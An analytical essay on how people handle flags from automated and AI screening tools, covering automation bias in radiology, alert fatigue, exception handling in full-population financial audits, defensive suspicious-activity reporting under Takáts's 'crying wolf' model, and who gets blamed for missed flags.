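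The same calculation is less favorable for missed cancers. Suppose an AI catches 80% of cancers and readers do 32 points worse on the rest, as in the British experiment. To break even, readers would have to find at least eight points more of the cancers the AI catches. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers, so they seem to have gained well over the amount needed to break even. A smaller experiment with 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms also found better accuracy with AI, with no evidence that reading took longer, according to RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*.

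Reviewers may not notice that they rely on the AI. Only four of the 65 radiologists in the brain-bleed survey said they looked less closely at a scan after the AI had called it negative. Their task and software differed from those in the eye-tracking experiment, but the contrast between the two results is a reason not to treat such answers as evidence of careful checking.

### What a falling response rate can prove

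Hospitals and security teams often measure alert fatigue by the share of alerts that staff ignore. If nurses receive 1,000 sepsis alerts, 40 of them real, and after some months respond to only 400, the number of real cases they miss depends on how they choose which alerts to answer.

| Alerts that nurses respond to | Real cases they reach | Real cases they ignore |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 40 | 0 |
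| 400, after a quick look at each patient | 36 | 4 |
| 400 at random | 16 | 24 |

The response rate is 40% in both of the lower rows. The 36 is an assumption about how much a quick look reveals. A repeat alert about a patient a doctor assessed an hour ago is also safe to ignore, and software that rescores patients all day will produce many of these. A falling response rate is therefore evidence of more missed errors only if somebody checks the ignored alerts.

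Giving alerts less weight can be reasonable and still harm patients. If 4% of alerts are correct and each takes five minutes to check, nurses spend about two hours for each real case. That is probably worth it if nobody else had noticed the sepsis, since the chance of dying rises by roughly 8% with each hour that treatment is late. It is a waste if the patient is already on antibiotics. Because false alarms take up the nurse's time but the patient bears the harm of a missed case, a nurse could sensibly ignore more alerts than a patient would want.

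A stronger claim is that people lose vigilance, becoming worse at judging the alerts they do open. Ndichu and colleagues include this in their definition of alert fatigue, as a drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift. The evidence they cite for this drop is mostly security analysts' accounts of their own work. Analysts also say they cope by switching off whole classes of alert or by looking only at those the software rates as severe, which leaves gaps that a skilled attacker can use.

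Experiments on rare targets come closest to testing the claim, and they mostly point to discounting. In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic but also raised false alarms on slightly fewer healthy scans (20% compared with 27%, a difference that could be chance). This is what one would expect if they had become more reluctant to say yes, because inattention alone would increase misses without reducing false alarms.

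Evidence on ordinary exhaustion is mixed. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) found two relevant surveys, both from China. In one, of 6,726 radiologists, burnout was slightly more common among those who used AI (40.9% versus 38.6%). In the other, radiologists who had used AI for longer reported less burnout. People who dislike AI or are already exhausted may use it differently, so neither survey can show whether using AI affects burnout.

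### What has helped

Fewer flags save time even when each is easy to dismiss. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in the British eye-tracking experiment, the median reading time was 25 seconds for a scan with no AI marks and 34 seconds for one with four or more. But raising the threshold for a mark also leaves more real cancers unmarked, and readers tend to miss those. Better software can reduce both false flags and missed findings. The radiologists who complained about false brain bleeds named a few recurring causes that a supplier could try to fix.

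Explanations may help people reject bad advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw an altered rating before making up their own minds, they followed it 36% of the time. This fell to 18% when a heatmap also showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI. But the heatmap session always came last, after the radiologists had read the same scans twice, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Naito cites research in which explanations often failed to reduce automation bias.

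Filippo Pesapane, who led that experiment, advises radiologists in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* to form their own reading before they open the AI's, and calls this the cheapest protection available. The advice is sensible, but the experiment gives it little support. When the radiologists read first and saw the AI's rating afterwards, they still changed a correct reading to match a wrong rating in 34% of cases, almost as often as when they saw the rating first. Pesapane also recommends writing down each disagreement, which would at least show a department where its software tends to fail.

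Ranking raises the share of real cases at the front of the queue, but they still seem rare unless the ranking is strong. In an editorial that Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe notes that removing half of all screening mammograms would raise the share with cancer only from about 0.4% to 0.8%. In the Swedish trial, by contrast, radiologists found a cancer in one in 14 scans (about 7%) with the top risk score.

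Parikh and Lexa say that reading similar cases in uninterrupted batches is efficient and that a run of normal scans reminds radiologists what normal anatomy looks like, but they do not show that batching reduces misses. Batching might work well if flags are also ranked by score. In laboratory searches, a short run of common targets with feedback made people more willing to report rare ones afterwards, so reviewers who begin a session with their highest-scoring flags may stay more alert for the rest. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI flags.

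The best-tested remedy is to mix in cases with known answers. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, 10% of which contained one. The students found more Ts when the researchers added 50 test screens with feedback, and they raised false alarms on fewer than 2.2% of the screens without a T. Scattering the test screens worked as well as showing them in one block. A further experiment suggested that the test screens helped by making Ts seem more common, and that the feedback mattered less.

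Feedback on ordinary cases may even backfire. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told the right answer after every image, probably because the answer was nearly always "nothing there".

Test cases help only with errors that resemble them. When Becker and colleagues' students searched for both a T and an O, they improved most on whichever letter appeared more often in the test screens. A bank that planted old fraud cases among its alerts might help its analysts catch those schemes but do little to help them catch new ones. Airports already project images of guns and explosives into X-rays of real bags, then tell the screener who spots one that it was a test. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the runs of common targets also increased false alarms, and *Comparing Breast Screening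 Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve people's ability to tell cancers from healthy scans any more than having two readers did.

Test cases also take up review time. In the students' experiment they made up a sixth of the work. If the benefit office used the same proportion, staff would open a sixth fewer real flags. To fix as many errors as before, they would have to raise the share they fix in the flags they open from 80% to 96%. If false flags had already lowered that share to 60%, it would have to rise only to 72%.

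## Full-population testing in financial audits

Auditors of company accounts have a more limited aim than radiologists, who try to find every cancer, or benefit staff, who try to correct every wrong payment they come across. They gather enough evidence to judge whether the accounts as a whole are free of errors big enough to matter. When software tests every transaction, it can leave auditors with thousands of exceptions, most of them harmless, and a few real errors too small to change their conclusion.

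### What an auditor concludes from a sample

An error is material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts, such as investors and lenders. Auditors set a threshold, called materiality, when they plan an audit. Small errors can add up, and tests will miss some, so auditors also set a lower threshold, performance materiality, to decide how much testing to do.

In the earlier example, £10,000 of errors in the sampled invoices projected to about £500,000 across all the company's sales. If materiality is £1 million and performance materiality is £700,000, the auditor asks the company to correct the £10,000 and considers how far the true total might exceed the estimate. If the margin below materiality seems wide enough, the auditor concludes that sales are not materially misstated, even though about £490,000 of errors probably remain in the accounts.

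Samples are bad at finding rare errors. If 50 of 50,000 invoices are wrong, a random sample of 60 has only about a 6% chance of including any of them. Missing them hardly affects the audit's conclusion if the errors are small, but it matters a lot if they are large or deliberate, so auditors also pick out large or unusual items to check.

### Testing every transaction

A full-population test applies the same check to every entry. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, gives an example in *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024). In it, software matches each of a company's payments to an approved purchase order and an invoice. Other tests check whether each invoice has the right VAT treatment or is within the approver's spending limit.

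AI extends full-population testing to documents that software could not easily read before. Wang and Vasudevan, in *From Sampling to Continuous Assurance*, describe auditors who compare a small selection of customer statements with the company's own records. AI can turn every statement into structured data and compare them all with those records. Machine learning can also pick out entries that look unusual without anyone writing a rule for them. *Applied Machine Learning to Anomaly Detection in Enterprise Purchase Processes* (2024) points out that hand-written rules will probably find only the errors that somebody expected.

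In *Examining the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Full Population Testing versus Traditional Sampling*, Huang, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on purchase transactions from public sources and found that full-population testing identified problematic transactions more effectively and efficiently. I expect purchases to suit it well, because each payment should have an order and an invoice behind it. But an audit team still has to find out which of the problematic transactions are really misstatements, and this takes most of the time.

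Extracting clean, complete records from a client's systems is also slow, often taking 30% to 40% of the initial audit time, according to Accountancy Age. In the Journal of Accountancy article *How firms are delivering value with audit data analytics* (2020), Ed Wilkins, a partner at Deloitte, said that a test built for one client adds hours to the first year's audit. He said Deloitte hoped to break even in the second year, and that by the third the test usually took less time than sampling. Wilkins led Deloitte's work on these tools, so this is a favourable account.

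Full-population tests produce many exceptions because they flag every departure from the expected pattern, including harmless ones that are common in ordinary business, such as part deliveries and late discounts. If 2% of two million entries fail a test, the auditor has 40,000 items to explain. At 15 minutes each, that takes 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six people.

### Four steps for dealing with exceptions

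Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published advice on this problem in *Addressing Exceptions in the use of Audit Data Analytics* (2021). Many auditors had told it that they struggled with the number of results, and most agreed that the usual cause was a badly scoped test. The FRC calls anything that doesn't match the auditor's expectation an outlier, and calls it an exception only once the auditor has ruled out a fault in the test or the data.

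The FRC's example is a test of sales. Each sale appears twice in a company's books, once as revenue and once as cash received or money a customer owes. The test flags any revenue entry without a matching entry for cash or customer debt.

This invented example shows how the steps work. A retailer has two million sales entries worth £80 million, with materiality set at £800,000 and performance materiality at £600,000. The first run produces 40,000 outliers.

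1. **Understand the outliers.** The auditor looks through them and finds that 36,000 are purchases that customers made with gift cards. These are normal sales.

2. **Refine the test.** The auditor adds gift cards to the list of acceptable matches and runs the test again. That leaves 4,000 exceptions worth £1 million. The auditor may also need to check the gift-card balance itself, because the test now relies on it.

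3. **Group what remains.** The exceptions fall into three groups with different causes.

4. **Investigate or sample.** The auditor checks every entry in the riskiest group and a sample from each of the others.

| Group | Entries | Value | Entries checked | Wrong | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales on the weekend when the tills got new software | 3,000 | £120,000 | 60 | 3 | £6,000 |
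| Online orders through a new payment company | 900 | £180,000 | 60 | 0 | none found |
| Entries typed in by hand | 100 | £700,000 | 100 | 4 | £50,000 |

The auditor spends 55 hours checking 220 entries instead of 40,000. The estimated error is £56,000, well below performance materiality. Although the sample of 60 online orders contained no errors, up to about 5% of that group could still be wrong, which would add only about £9,000.

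The FRC also warns that when auditors sample within groups, the untested items in any one line of the accounts should not exceed materiality. Here the untested items total about £286,000. If the entries typed in by hand had been worth £7 million, the auditor could not have tested only a few of them.

An auditor can sample exceptions because the aim is to estimate the total error. If the benefit office sampled its flags, it would learn roughly how many claims were wrong but leave most of them uncorrected. The retailer can search for and correct all the wrong till sales entries, probably about 150 of the 3,000, because the auditor has found the cause.

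Accountancy Age describes a British case of this kind, in which a system setting caused a manufacturer to record cheap purchases as long-term assets. But the article argues that firms should give up sampling, and it doesn't name the audit firm or the client or give any amounts. Readers therefore can't check its claim that the pattern created a risk of material misstatement.

### Entries that pass the test

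In the retailer's first test, 1.96 million entries passed, but passing does not make an entry correct. If a manager invents a sale to a customer who doesn't exist, the books will show a matching debt and the entry will pass. The auditor can catch the invented sale only by testing the debts, for example by asking customers whether they owe the money.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the auditing rules that most countries use, makes the general point in *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* that auditors need evidence about the whole population, including the items a test did not single out. They can use work from elsewhere in the audit, as with the customer debts, or carry out separate checks.

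Performance materiality therefore still applies when software tests every entry. The IAASB gives several reasons:

- A test of recorded sales cannot find a sale or a debt that nobody recorded.

- The test may not address the risk that managers override the company's controls.

- Someone may have removed records that looked wrong while cleaning the data.

- The auditor may have misunderstood the business or misread the results.

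*Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) argues that full coverage significantly reduces audit risk by eliminating sampling bias. Full coverage does eliminate sampling bias, but none of the four problems above comes from sampling. *Full Population Testing*, which describes a method for scoring changes in account balances by how suspicious they look, makes a more careful claim. The method identifies the part of the population that is free of errors "with respect to the auditors' tests", so an entry can pass all of those tests and still be false.

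Auditors don't have to investigate every anomaly when they use a test only to decide where to look further. The IAASB describes an auditor who sees unexpectedly high sales of some products in certain months and learns from the sales director that a new bonus plan rewarded staff for selling them. The auditor doesn't need to explain each sale at that stage, but now has more reason to suspect fictitious sales after the plan began and changes the later tests accordingly. The PCAOB's research found that auditors mainly use this kind of analysis to assess risk, although some increasingly use it as direct evidence too.

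### What US rules require

The PCAOB changed its rules because they covered sampling in detail but did not specify what auditors must do about items they flag when testing specific transactions or every transaction. The PCAOB says the changes apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so most auditors are applying them for the first time to 2026 accounts.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, investigating the items that full-population testing flags is part of the auditor's response to the risk of misstatement. The auditor should determine whether the items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's financial controls. An explanation from managers is not enough evidence by itself.

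The rules do not set how many items auditors must investigate. Several respondents to the PCAOB's consultation asked whether auditors could sample the items or had to check every one. The PCAOB did not set a rule because situations vary too much, but it gave examples. If customers' payments differ from their invoices only because exchange rates moved, and the contracts allow for this, the auditor may be able to treat the differences as one group. Grouping may not be appropriate when the items are unrelated.

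Respondents also asked whether testing every transaction provides sufficient evidence if the test flags none. The PCAOB declined to guarantee that either. For example, software might match every invoice to a shipping record and find no differences. Both records come from the company, so an auditor may still need to check a sample of documents from outside it, such as customers' orders and payments.

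Under a further rule, auditors who choose specific items to test, such as all sales above a certain amount, should consider whether the remaining items could reasonably contain a material misstatement and, if so, test those too. The rules were written with data analysis in mind and do not deal specifically with AI.

### When refining a test hides real errors

In the retailer's audit, refining the test to accept gift-card entries removed 36,000 outliers. This was reasonable, but it also made one kind of fraud harder to detect. A shop that sells a gift card owes the customer goods and should record revenue only when the customer spends the card. A manager who wants to inflate sales can move money from the gift-card balance into revenue even though no customer has spent anything. The refined test accepts these entries, which the first version would have flagged.

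If 50 of the 36,000 entries were of this kind and worth £10,000 each, the refinement would hide £500,000 of false sales, about nine times the error the auditor found elsewhere. A narrower change, such as accepting a gift-card entry only when the amount matches a card redeemed at a till, would avoid most of this risk. Checking the gift-card balance separately would also help.

Refining a test removes noise when the auditor has learned why the flagged items are normal and a false entry could not easily look the same. Refining it because it flagged too many items hides errors. The FRC lists three poor reasons for changing a test: to reduce the work, to match last year's number of outliers, and to avoid the results of data known to be bad. An auditor without enough time should change the audit plan to make time.

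This conflicts with the advice for the benefit office, which does best by setting its AI to raise about as many flags as staff can review. The office wants to correct as many errors as it can with the staff it has, and it can admit that some will remain. An auditor, however, signs an opinion on the accounts as a whole. If the auditor raises the threshold because the team is busy, the opinion rests on less evidence than it seems to. Deadlines and budgets make this tempting, and a change made to save time can look like a sensible refinement on paper.

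The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) describes an imaginary audit firm that builds a tool to look for fraud in journals, the entries that staff make in a company's books. The tool combines simple rules with AI that scores how unusual each entry looks. The firm keeps the rules because this kind of AI compares entries with each other, so if a company always posts something to the wrong account, those entries look normal.

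The firm has to decide how much weight each check gets and how high an entry's combined score must be before the team follows up. An entry that fails one check might not count as high risk. In most cases the new tool flags about as many entries as the old method or fewer, but the firm did not set that as a goal.

The tool scores some journals as high risk because their values are uncommon for entries with that description at that time of day. The team checks them and finds that the values are correct. It then asks why correct values looked odd, and suspects that the other journals with that description, which the tool had passed, might be the strange ones. It finds that somebody had given those journals the wrong description. The transactions were genuine, so there was no fraud. A hurried auditor would have marked the flags as false alarms, perhaps adjusted the tool to ignore them in future,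 and missed the mistake.

The case is fictional and ends conveniently, but it shows why the reason for a false flag is worth recording before anyone adjusts the system to stop raising such flags. It also supports checking some unflagged entries.

### What auditors gain from following up

In the retailer's audit, 213 of the 220 entries the auditor checked were fine. An auditor who spends a week this way uses up part of the budget and finds few problems.

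Auditing standards require professional scepticism, which means questioning the evidence instead of accepting the first explanation. Experiments indicate that supervisors judge an auditor's scepticism partly by its results. When it uncovers a misstatement, they tend to see the extra cost as a normal part of the audit that benefits the team. They give the auditor less credit when it finds nothing, even though the cost can be just as high. Full-population testing makes this problem worse if it produces many more false exceptions, because most of the follow-up then finds nothing, even when it was sensible.

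One remedy is to reward auditors for asking good questions even when the answers are innocent. Economic theory predicts that auditors would then ask more good questions, but accounting researchers have argued that rewards could instead make them think about their own interests and become less sceptical. A firm that introduces such rewards would have to check whether follow-up improves.

Nurses and radiologists discount alarms that are usually wrong, and auditors have an extra reason to do so if their managers value a finished file more than a thorough one. But an unexplained exception stays in the file, where a regulator or court may later find it. The risk of discovery might encourage auditors to investigate properly, or just to write a plausible explanation and move on.

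### What regulators know about the effect on quality

The FRC asked Britain's six largest audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) how they approve and monitor automated tools. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) found that none of them formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They mostly monitored how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. Only one firm compared usage with targets.

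The firms tested whether tools worked as intended before releasing them. But a tool can match every invoice correctly and still make an audit worse if the team ignores the exceptions or reads too much into a clean result. Only two firms stated the tools' limits on their approval forms, while others left this to training and guidance. The firms answered in 2024, when they were already planning to develop their monitoring, so practice may have improved.

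In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on generative AI and AI agents. It expects firms to monitor the tools continuously and assess any effect on audit quality, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). The guidance also lists misreading AI output among the main risks, according to Board Agenda's *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* (2026). The IAASB (2026) plans non-binding guidance on approving and monitoring AI tools.

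PCAOB inspectors have found auditors who broke the rules when evaluating items that data tests had flagged. This is direct evidence that follow-up sometimes fails, but it does not show how often, or whether the same teams would have done better with a sample.

Outside researchers cannot see which tools an audit firm uses on each client. *Reimagining audits through data analytics*, from Singapore Management University, describes a study that instead measured firms' investment in staff with data skills. That is a sensible proxy, since much of the software is free and staff are the main expense. But firms that hire more data specialists may also have better auditors or easier clients, so a link between this hiring and better audits would be weak evidence that testing every transaction improved them. Firms could find out more directly by using both sampling and full-population testing on some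 of the same clients and recording the hours spent, the exceptions investigated and the misstatements that clients then corrected.

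## Who is blamed for a missed error or an ignored flag

Flags in other fields leave a record, just as unexplained exceptions do in an audit file, and that record can make an organisation look worse even as its work improves. When the benefit office opened 20,000 claims at random, it left 4,920 errors uncorrected and had no record of them. With the looser AI it leaves only 3,673, but its own system flagged 3,173 of these, and nobody opened 2,841 of those 3,173.

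A claimant who lost money through one of those 2,841 errors can show that the office had a warning. The office can answer that it had 34,250 unopened flags and that eleven in twelve were false, but the lawsuit is about a single claim. The surest way to avoid such lawsuits is to switch the AI off, which would leave no record of ignored flags. The office would then correct 80 errors instead of 1,327.

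An alert can trigger an American bank's legal duty to report a suspicious transaction. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) explains that banks must report transactions of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have "reason to suspect" that something is wrong. They generally have 30 days to report after first detecting the facts. Bank examiners do not treat an alert on its own as detection, but the FFIEC's manual recommends reviewing alerts promptly, so leaving them unread is no defence.

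Dismissing a flag quickly also leaves a record. In the Dutch study of chest X-rays, the software company's radiologist dismissed 5,242 flags in about three seconds each. If one of those patients turned out to have had lung cancer, a lawyer would ask about how quickly the radiologist dismissed the flag.

### How mock jurors judge a missed flag

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed a chest abnormality, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. Each juror read one of five versions chosen at random, one without AI and four with different information about an AI. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, warned that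 a miss could count against a radiologist more with AI than without it. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the experiment also suggested that jurors blame the radiologist less when they know how often the AI is wrong.

That paper reports a follow-up in which 282 jurors read about one case. A 50-year-old arrived at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. Doctors gave the patient a blood-thinning drug, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Some jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it. The others read that the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing the AI's result, and had reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

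AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that 74.7% of jurors in the first group decided against the radiologist, compared with 52.9% in the second. If the groups were about equal in size, the true gap is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, but these percentages give 41%. AuntMinnie also reports that 56.3% decided against a radiologist who had no AI. This is a rough comparison because the figure probably comes from the earlier experiment, since the follow-up had only two groups.

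The injury and the radiologist's decision were the same in both versions, so jurors seem to have been judging how carefully the radiologist worked. This gives radiologists a legal reason to read each scan before they open the AI's result, as Pesapane advises. Reading first may protect them more than it protects patients, since it did little to stop radiologists from following wrong ratings in Pesapane's experiment.

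A lawsuit also gives jurors an unrepresentative view of the AI, because patients sue only when the flag was right. In the Scottish breast screening study, the AI flagged 1,345 scans that two radiologists had cleared, and the panel found cancer in 11 of those women. If the panel had missed a twelfth cancer, a jury might hear about that woman but not about the hundreds of false flags the panel rightly rejected. Telling mock jurors the AI's error rate helps to correct this, but they read only a short written case, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and discusses the verdict.

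Auditors may have a similar problem. In a 2010 experiment by the accounting researcher Andrew Reffett, mock jurors were more likely to hold auditors liable for missing a fraud if the auditors had looked for that kind of fraud than if they hadn't. The experiment didn't involve AI, but if the result carries over, auditors who test every transaction could be more likely to be held liable for the frauds they miss, because they will have looked for more kinds of fraud.

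### How punishing misses leads to too many reports

Nobody sues a bank for sending the police a useless report. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, built a mathematical model of what banks do when only misses carry a penalty. It has a bank, a government and one transaction, and works in five steps:

1. The transaction is money laundering with a certain probability.
2. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction. If it does, it sees a signal, which is usually right, that the transaction looks either suspicious or normal.
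3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government learns only that the bank filed, not how strong its suspicion was.
4. The government decides how hard to investigate. More effort improves its chance of finding the truth but costs more.
5. If the government proves money laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. Reporting an innocent customer carries no fine.

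These invented numbers fit the model. Out of 1,000 transactions, 100 are money laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The bank sees 180 transactions that look suspicious, including 90 that are laundering, and 820 that look normal, including 10 that are laundering. Monitoring costs $10 per transaction, and a report costs $50. Suppose the government does best when its chance of finding the truth about a transaction equals the probability that the transaction is laundering.

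If the bank reports only the 180 suspicious transactions, the government has a 50% chance of finding the truth about each of them and a 1.2% chance for each of the others. It proves about 45 cases of laundering. If the bank reports all 1,000 transactions, the government learns nothing from a report. It then has a 10% chance of finding the truth about each transaction and proves ten cases with the same total amount of investigation.

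The size of the fine determines whether the bank also reports transactions that look normal. Such a transaction has a 1.2% chance of being laundering and, if it is, a 1.2% chance of being discovered by the government. The bank can therefore expect a fine for about one in 6,700 of the normal-looking transactions it doesn't report. Reporting them all, at $50 each, is cheaper once the fine exceeds about $336,000.

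| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Cases proved | Bank's costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about $2,100 | Neither monitors nor reports | 0 | 10 | none, apart from fines |
| $17,300 to $336,000 | Reports what looks suspicious | 180 | 45 | $19,000 |
| Above $336,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 10 | $60,000 |

When the fine is between $2,100 and $17,300, neither the bank nor the government settles on one fixed policy. Takáts calls the rise and fall in proven cases the "Information Laffer curve", after the curve in economics that shows tax revenue falling once rates get too high. Very high fines are worse than none, because the government proves the same ten cases either way and the bank spends $60,000 with no benefit.

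Fines on banks for missing a case should fall as the crime gets more serious, but lawmakers tend to raise them. If money laundering did 50% more harm, the government would investigate 50% harder, making a bank more likely to be caught missing a case. The fine that triggers blanket reporting would then drop from $336,000 to $224,000.

Cheaper reports can also lead the bank to report everything. If a report cost $5 instead of $50, this would happen at any fine above about $33,600, so a $100,000 fine that used to work well would now bring the government too many reports. If a report cost less than about $1.39 and monitoring still cost $10, no fine would work, because any fine high enough to make the bank monitor would also make it report everything. Cheaper monitoring alone does not cause this problem. In this model, AI that reads transactions cheaply is therefore useful, but AI that makes reports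 cheap to file requires lower fines or a fee for each report. Takáts proposed such a fee in 2006 and suggested returning the money to the industry so that banks would pay no more overall.

The model's main weakness is step three. A real suspicious activity report has names, amounts and a written account, and investigators can search it years later. If police could use software to rank reports by content, extra reports would do less to hide the useful ones. Ranking would help most with reports in which the bank explains a real suspicion, and less with those it files only because it could not confirm that a transaction was innocent.

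### Evidence for and against crying wolf

Takáts found that American data fitted the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that institutions seemed to think filing more reports would keep them out of trouble.

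This is weak evidence, as it covers only a few years and nobody can measure how much laundering there was. Prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks. But the number of suspicious activity reports filed by American institutions has continued to rise, from fewer than 700,000 in 2004 to 4.8 million in 2025, although more kinds of business now have to file them.

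It is much harder to find out whether the extra reports are useful. Banks file cash transaction reports automatically above $10,000, without deciding that anything is suspicious, so the finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of them does not test the model. The Wolfsberg Group states that there is no reliable evidence of a proportionate increase in useful information. It also admits that its members measure their own systems by the number of alerts and the share that become reports, so the banks don't know either. The group thinks the best guide would be feedback from the authorities about which reports helped.

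The best evidence against the crying wolf effect comes from Italy. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) examined how banks' reporting changed after inspections. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This evidence is stronger than Takáts's because it uses detailed data on individual banks before and after inspections. However, it doesn't contradict his model, in which moderate pressure improves reporting and only excessive pressure ruins it. The pressure on Italian banks may have been moderate enough to improve their reporting.

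Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that private firms filed more reports of lower quality in most of the countries they compared, because the firms feared sanctions for not reporting. This did not happen in the Netherlands, so defensive reporting is common but not inevitable.

### American attempts to cut useless reports

In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators issued guidance to discourage low-value reports. It says that cash transactions just below the $10,000 limit do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report, and that banks do not have to record why they decided against filing one. Such a record could later be used against the bank, though a cautious bank may keep writing it anyway.

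FinCEN (2026) proposed a wider reform in April. Once a bank had properly set up its anti-money-laundering programme, regulators could take certain kinds of action only over the most serious failings in how it ran the programme, and federal banking regulators would have to consult FinCEN first. The Federal Reserve proposed similar rules in July, focused on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The law firm still described these as proposals in late October. The FinCEN rule would take effect a year after FinCEN issues the final version.

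In Takáts's terms, the reform makes a fine less likely but not smaller, which should reduce defensive reporting much as a smaller fine would. It resembles the "safe harbor" that Takáts suggested, a fine-free period for banks that report well. But the reform doesn't penalise useless reports or charge for them. K2 Integrity's *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule* lists other omissions, including changes to the reports themselves and more openness about how law enforcement uses them. Without that openness, banks still can't learn which reports to stop filing.

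According to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, the proposal would also let a bank point to its use of AI as a sign that its programme works, as long as the AI produces demonstrable results. If regulators count alerts or reports as results, banks will have a new reason to produce more of them.

A smaller change in September 2026 may help more with defensive reports on transactions that a bank cannot verify by itself. Regulators confirmed that banks may ask customers about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money, as long as they do not reveal that a report exists. Customers can sometimes settle the question with an invoice.

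In *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, the Wolfsberg Group urges banks to separate good past reports from defensive ones before using them to train AI. Otherwise the AI will learn to flag the kinds of cases that banks reported to protect themselves. The group also wants banks to be ready to tell supervisors that a better system may miss some of what the old one caught.

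### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system and so protects the technology and the company behind it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Much of the blame went to the pilots, who had to take over suddenly, in confusing conditions, after automation had left them little practice at flying by hand.

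Reviewers can end up in the same position. In the sepsis simulation by Chan and colleagues, the physician assistant had time to check at most half of the patients. If a hospital ran its alerts this way and a flagged patient died without being checked, the physician assistant would be the last person who could have acted, even though somebody else had chosen the threshold, the number of staff and the software.

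The mock-jury experiment has the same focus on the nearest person. Jurors had to say whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. If they had been asked whether the hospital allowed enough time for a second reading, some might have blamed the hospital. The finding that a second reading protects the radiologist could also make things worse for overworked staff if juries come to expect one on every flagged scan and hospitals don't provide the time.

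It is hard to find a clear case in which a reviewer under blanket review took the blame for a queue that nobody could have cleared, though employers may deal with such cases in private. Michigan's faulty unemployment fraud system did the most harm to the claimants it accused, but they had no part in running it, so they don't fit Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. For now, that idea is a plausible warning about blanket review and not a documented pattern.

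### When the blame reaches managers

A record of ignored flags can also be used against the people in charge. In 2017 Thomas Haider, the former head of compliance at the money-transfer company MoneyGram, agreed to pay $250,000 and accepted a three-year ban from compliance work at any money transmitter. Haider admitted failing to close outlets despite strong information that they were involved in fraud. Haider had also organised the department so that the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally didn't receive the fraud team's data on those outlets. The penalty went to Haider, who had set up this system, rather than to the analysts, who had the least control over it.

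In the largest recent case, the US Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against Bank of America in October 2026, according to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML* (2026). The bank had failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time. It admitted breaking the law willfully, which can include reckless disregard in civil cases of this kind. The conduct lasted from at least January 2018 to July 2025.

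Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* reports the Treasury's charges that the bank put revenue first and kept compliance resources to a minimum. The Treasury also said that key staff lacked training, that suspicious transactions went uninvestigated for long periods, and that the bank relied heavily on police inquiries and warnings from other banks instead of its own systems. The bank replied that it had invested billions in compliance and was "far along" in fixing the problems.

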